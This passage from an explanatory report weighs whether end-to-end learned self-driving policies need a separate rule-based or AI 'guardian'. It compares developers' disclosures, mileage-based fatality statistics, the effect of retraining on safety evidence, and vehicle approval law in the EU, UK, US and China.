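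Motional's test with a cyclist directly shows that rule-based systems overrode a learned planner, but it reveals little about the guardrail's sensors or how often it intervenes needlessly. The explanation system described in *Motional and MIT AI explains self-driving car decisions* (Daws, 2026) does not replace those rules.

### Autoware's planned guardian

Autoware's roadmap describes a guardrail in more detail than most companies do, but Autoware has not built it yet. The project plans to pair a learned driving model, which may rely on cameras, with separate "safety perception" that can use lidar and radar. A "safety guardian" would compare the two and send the final trajectory to the controller. Developers could write the safety perception as transparent rules or train it as another network.

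Autoware expects the guardian to help when bad weather or an obstruction hides an obstacle from the driving model. Radar works well in fog, but it is much less reliable at detecting a child behind a parked van, because the van can block every sensor on the car. Roadside sensors, which are optional in Autoware's design, could help there, as long as the car can still drive safely when the connection fails.

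Version 2.0.0 of the software contains none of this hybrid design. Autoware's existing component for rejecting candidate trajectories is related, but the release does not launch it. But the code is public, so outsiders can read and test its rules, which they cannot do with Waymo's or GM's.

### The answers compared

In the table, "not disclosed" means only that the statements discussed so far don't contain the answer. None of them includes a rate of missed hazards or needless interventions for a guardrail in a commercial car. The table leaves out Chinese makers such as Huawei, so it doesn't show whether or how they check their networks.

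| Developer | What is checked | What does the checking | Checker's sensors | After a rejection | Public evidence about the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayve | Not disclosed | A human driver; any software checker not disclosed | Not disclosed; role of Nissan's lidar unclear | The human takes over | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Every proposed trajectory | Separate AI-based layer | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Company description only |
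| GM | Trajectories | Limits on physics, drivable space and safety margins | Not disclosed; may use the policy's perception | Not disclosed | Company description only |
| Waabi | Faults; checks on plans not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Minimal-risk manoeuvre after a fault | Not disclosed |
| Motional | Not disclosed in general | Rule-based systems | Not disclosed | Braking, in the cyclist test | Road tests with a cyclist |
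| Autoware (planned) | The learned model's output | Safety guardian | Lidar and radar, optionally roadside sensors | Not disclosed | None for the guardian; code for a related validator |
| NVIDIA | End-to-end trajectory | Evaluator and classical stack | Not disclosed | Classical stack drives | Emergency-braking tests, but none of the arbitration |
| Tesla | Imminent collisions | Emergency braking; separation from the policy not disclosed | Not disclosed | Braking | Counts of activations |
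| Zoox | Planned trajectory | Collision Avoidance System | Lidar, radar, cameras and infrared | Intervention; details not disclosed | Recall filings that do not isolate the checker |

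## Judging the claim that end-to-end driving cannot be certified without a separate guardian

Waymo calls its validation layer non-negotiable for driverless service, while Wayve's chief executive has argued against hard constraints around a learned driver. Many safety engineers side with Waymo and believe that an end-to-end policy cannot be certified without a separate guardian, a component that can overrule it. Their argument has four steps:

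1. Engineers cannot verify the network by inspecting it, because its weights do not reveal how it will drive in a new situation.
2. Testing could replace inspection only over an impractical number of miles, because fatal crashes are rare.
3. Developers retrain the network often, and each update weakens the evidence from the previous version.
4. Assurance must therefore rest on a simpler component that engineers can verify.

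The idea behind the fourth step is much older than neural driving. Engineers of critical systems have long held that they should rely on a component only if they understand nearly everything it can do, and should guard any other component with a simpler one. Zheng and colleagues apply this principle to large neural networks in cars and other machines. They would keep these networks out of the system's trusted core and supervise learned controllers with a Simplex architecture.

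"Certified" can mean that an authority permits the car or that evidence shows it is safe. The four steps are about evidence, and the legal question has a different answer.

### How many miles testing would take

The best-known calculation comes from Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND. Let $R$ be the probability of driving one mile without a death. If a fleet drives $n$ miles without a death, the confidence that it is at least this reliable is $C=1-R^n$. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing at 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse takes

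$$n=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})}\approx 275\ \text{million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

This is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Deaths that another driver caused count too, since the human rate includes them.

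A good system could easily fail this test. A car twice as safe as the human average has a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and even one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate a fatality rate near the human one to within 20%, and about 96 people would die during that driving.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye set a much stricter target. They put the human rate at one death per million hours of driving and argue that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. They estimate that showing this would take a billion hours of testing, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph. That distance is too short for 95% confidence, because a car that only just met the target would have a 37% chance of completing it without a death, and a slightly worse car would have nearly the same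 chance. Reaching 95% confidence would take about 90 billion miles without a death.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on a normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and offers a method for zero to ten fatal crashes instead. The objection doesn't affect the 275-million-mile figure, which is calculated directly from the probability of seeing no deaths.

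The required distance therefore varies more than 300-fold with the target. A large fleet can drive far enough to show that it matches human drivers, but only after it has begun carrying passengers. Showing a thousandfold improvement through driving distance alone is not realistic.

### What an update does to the evidence

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that changing a single line of planning code means the safety data must be collected again, because nobody can know whether the change introduced a new failure. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, makes a similar point about larger changes. If Waymo switched to end-to-end learning, Koopman says in Yoshida's *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, the result would be "a completely different vehicle", and any claim that the old safety data still applied would be suspect.

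Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets a new network every six weeks, so each version drives 24 million miles. Even with no deaths, those miles alone show only that the version's fatality rate is below 12.5 per 100 million miles, which is more than 11 times the human rate.

Discarding all earlier evidence is too strict, however, because two successive versions usually share most of their training data and behavior, and a developer can compare them on the same simulated routes. It is still hard to decide how much the old version's miles should count as evidence for the new one, because retraining a single network can change its driving in any situation, whereas with separate modules engineers can sometimes confine a change to one module and retest what depends on it.

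Keeping the same guardian makes it only partly easier to recertify the system after the policy changes. A proof that the guardian's code applies a braking rule correctly remains valid. But the guardian may have to catch a different number of dangerous proposals, so it and the new policy still need to be tested together.

### Rare situations and failed corrections

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023), both Mobileye executives, also raise an objection that does not depend on counting miles. In *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?*, they argue that a developer must be able to fix a reproducible mistake immediately without making the car worse elsewhere, and they call end-to-end systems "an engineering nightmare" in this respect. They also want regulators to be able to decide how a car balances safety against progress, such as how slowly it passes parked cars that might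 hide a child. A developer can set that speed directly with a rule, but can only try to train a network to follow it.

*Autonomous decisions* (Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, 2024) illustrates how long corrections could take. Suppose the network handles 1,000 kinds of rare situation badly, and each occurs once in a billion hours. Together they cause a failure every million hours. To reach Mobileye's target of one failure in 10 million hours, the developer must eliminate 900 of them. A million cars, each driving an hour a day, would encounter about one a day, so by the paper's estimate the corrections would take around three years.

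That estimate is too low for their own example, because discoveries slow down as fewer kinds of rare situations remain. With 500 left, the fleet encounters one only every two days. The waiting times add up to about 6.3 years, even if retraining fixes every case at the first attempt and creates no new ones. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz acknowledge that nobody knows whether real rare situations follow this pattern.

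Retraining may not work on the first attempt. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* cites a school district's failed effort to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. Koopman suspects that end-to-end learning makes bad behavior harder to remove, but describes this as speculation.

A guardian can cover many rare situations with one rule. A rule against driving into solid objects applies to a fallen wardrobe and an overturned trailer, even if neither appeared in training. A guardian helps much less when the meaning of an object matters. In Koopman's example, a person is touching a pole with a stop sign on it. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign.

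Koopman doesn't call for a separate checker in either article, but points out that robotaxi companies already rely on remote staff for situations their software cannot handle, and considers this acceptable if it works. The car must recognise that it needs help, but machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The remote assistant may then need tens of seconds to understand the scene, and can still make a mistake that the car cannot detect. Remote help is therefore too slow to stop a car from pulling out in front of a lorry, although it can get a stationary car moving again.

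These arguments are against relying on a network alone, but their proponents accept a large role for learning. By July 2025, Mobileye was describing its Compound AI architecture as a blend of end-to-end learning and purpose-built parts.

### How much testing a guardian saves

A guardian appears to reduce the mileage problem by dividing it in two. The rate of fatal errors is

$$P(\text{fatal error})=P(\text{dangerous proposal})\times P(\text{missed}\mid\text{dangerous proposal})$$

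Suppose the target is one fatal error per billion miles, about one-eleventh of the human fatality rate. Testing the whole car would take 3 billion miles without a death. With a guardian, the developer could instead show that the policy makes at most one potentially fatal proposal per 10 million miles, and that the guardian misses at most 1% of those. At 95% confidence for each, this would take 30 million miles without a potentially fatal proposal and 300 potentially fatal proposals without a miss.

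But a policy that makes one dangerous proposal per 10 million miles needs 3 billion miles to produce 300 of them, the same distance as before. The developer can save miles only by creating dangerous proposals artificially or by proving something about the guardian. Artificial proposals may be easier for the guardian to catch than the policy's real mistakes. The case for a guardian therefore depends on the argument's last step, that engineers can verify the guardian in a way they cannot verify the policy.

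### The guardian also has to see the road

A guardian for road driving must detect pedestrians, which normally requires another neural network, whereas an aircraft's guardian can do a lot with altitude and airspeed. Engineers cannot verify the perception network by inspection either, so the verification problem moves from the policy to the guardian's perception.

Proponents of guardians partly concede this. Zheng and colleagues write that sensor noise and unfamiliar conditions inevitably affect any explicit scene description, and they warn against treating the description as "unquestionable ground truth". They want perception components to report when their output is uncertain or when they are operating outside the conditions they were designed for. Such reports would help when a camera detects that it is blinded, but not when a network assigns high confidence to a wrong output.

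The AI-based validation layer that Waymo (2026) describes has the same difficulty. Waymo's main model also outputs explicit objects and road elements, partly so that software can check for errors while the car drives, but this check cannot catch objects the model missed.

Moving the problem still has advantages. Some rules, such as limits on the car's own motion, need no learned perception, and a geometric lidar detector can find stationary obstacles without training. Perception is also easier to test than driving. Mobileye points out that two people will agree on whether there was a car ahead, but may disagree on whether pulling out in front of it was right. Engineers can therefore measure missed detections on recordings, and can reuse the recordings when the driving policy changes. Safety standards also let developers split a strict requirement between components if they are sufficiently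 independent.

How much a guardian helps then depends on which errors are more common. If perception misses a hazard with probability $p$, the car fails to avoid a correctly detected hazard with probability $q$, and it fails to avoid a missed one with probability $r$, the risk per hazard is

$$(1-p)\,q+p\,r$$

When $q$ is much larger than $pr$, most crashes come from bad decisions about things the car detected. A guardian can prevent these even if it shares the policy's perception. When $pr$ is larger, the guardian needs better perception to reduce crashes by much.

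*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports the first pattern in a mathematical model of junctions. The risk depended mainly on how often the driving policy and its safety monitors failed after correct detection, and changing the other parameters hardly mattered. This result depends on the chosen values, which made perception failures rare. Perfect perception would not make a policy safe, but the model doesn't show which kind of error contributes most to the risk in real cars.

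### Evidence from large fleets

Fleets are now large enough to weaken the second step of the argument, at least for injuries. In Kalra and Paddock's data, US drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet could show that its rate is no worse with under 4 million injury-free miles.

Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles without a driver, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026). The company calculates that they were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the reduction as 82%, which implies about 185 injury crashes instead of 1,026. With numbers this large, chance could change the reduction by only about three percentage points, which matters less than the choice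 of human drivers for comparison.

An outside analysis found a similar effect. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same places. It found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes overall. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. Because results varied this much between cities, a good average is weak evidence about how the cars would perform in a new one.

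Waymo's total is close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but this does not mean that its cars have passed that test, which requires a count of deaths and a system that stayed the same throughout. These injury comparisons do not count deaths. According to the notes for the Center for Auto Safety's podcast episode *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, Waymo needs about a billion more miles of data to support its safety claims. At the human rate, about 11 deaths would occur over a billion miles, which is enough for a rough comparison.

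Fewer crashes on average may also not be enough. Koopman and Widen argue that an acceptable car must meet several criteria at once, including not shifting risk onto vulnerable people and not driving negligently. For example, a fleet could cause half as many deaths as human drivers and still kill more pedestrians. Similarly, *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires a failure rate no higher than that of humans, but also calls for developers to eliminate unreasonable risks and disclose which risks they consider unreasonable. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note that drunk and distracted drivers make the human average worse, so it is a low standard for a machine.

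More importantly, Waymo's record comes from cars with a guardian, so it does not show that a guardian is unnecessary. It is good evidence that driving can demonstrate the safety of a learned system and its guardian together, at least for injuries. A comparable record would count against the need for a guardian only if it came from driverless cars without one.

A developer might collect such a record through a business plan like Wayve's. In Sequoia Capital's interview, Kendall describes spreading costs over "one large intelligence" that adapts quickly to many carmakers' vehicles. If many fleets ran the same network, their combined miles would accumulate faster. But cameras, brakes and local traffic would differ between fleets, so the developer would have to show that miles in one car count as evidence for another. The early miles would also need human supervisors, whose interventions would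 prevent the developer from seeing what the network would have done alone.

### What the law requires

Approval rules mostly specify what a car must do and what evidence its maker must supply. They generally leave the software's architecture to the developer.

| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171, for Level 2 driver assistance | The driver remains responsible, the car monitors the driver's attention, and assessors audit the safety design |
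| UN Regulation 157, for Level 3 lane keeping | The car avoids foreseeable and preventable collisions and performs a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver does not respond |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, for fully automated vehicles | The maker shows that the system is free of unreasonable risk, and authorities assess its documentation, safety management and test results |
| Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation | A technology that conflicts with existing rules can get an exemption if it is at least as safe |
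| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The car can drive safely and legally without human control, with careful and competent human drivers as the minimum standard |
| US federal law | The maker certifies that the vehicle meets federal standards, without prior federal approval of its driving software |
| China's GB/T 44721-2024, a recommended standard | The system meets general technical requirements for automated driving |

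None of these rules, as adopted, requires a separate checker for an end-to-end policy. The general UN regulation for automated driving, drafted for adoption in 2026, is built around a safety case. China has been drafting mandatory standards, which may be more specific than its recommended one.

Automatic emergency braking, which EU law requires on new cars, is the closest thing to a compulsory guardrail. It can intervene when a driver or a policy fails to brake. But the law sets how the system must perform in defined tests and does not require it to detect obstacles independently of the policy.

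The claim is wrong as a statement about law. Tesla applied for European approval by citing driver supervision and test results, without describing a separate checker. In the US, it self-certified the Cybercab and put it into commercial service, although regulators are auditing that certification.

Legal permission can be weak evidence of safety, especially where makers certify themselves. Koopman (2023), in *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told Congress that US regulations placed no meaningful limits on companies' ability to develop fully autonomous vehicles. The car industry usually defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, interprets this as "not dangerous enough to be recalled" and compares it with food, where "non-toxic" is a lower standard than "edible".

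A safety case sets a higher standard if the authority examines it critically, and a guardian could then become necessary in practice. An assessor might ask what stops the car if the network plans to drive through a red light. A Level 2 developer can point to the driver. A Level 4 developer without a guardian would have to show that the version of the network about to go on sale makes such plans rarely enough in the places where it will drive. A developer with a guardian can answer more directly, but would still have to show how often the guardian misreads the light.
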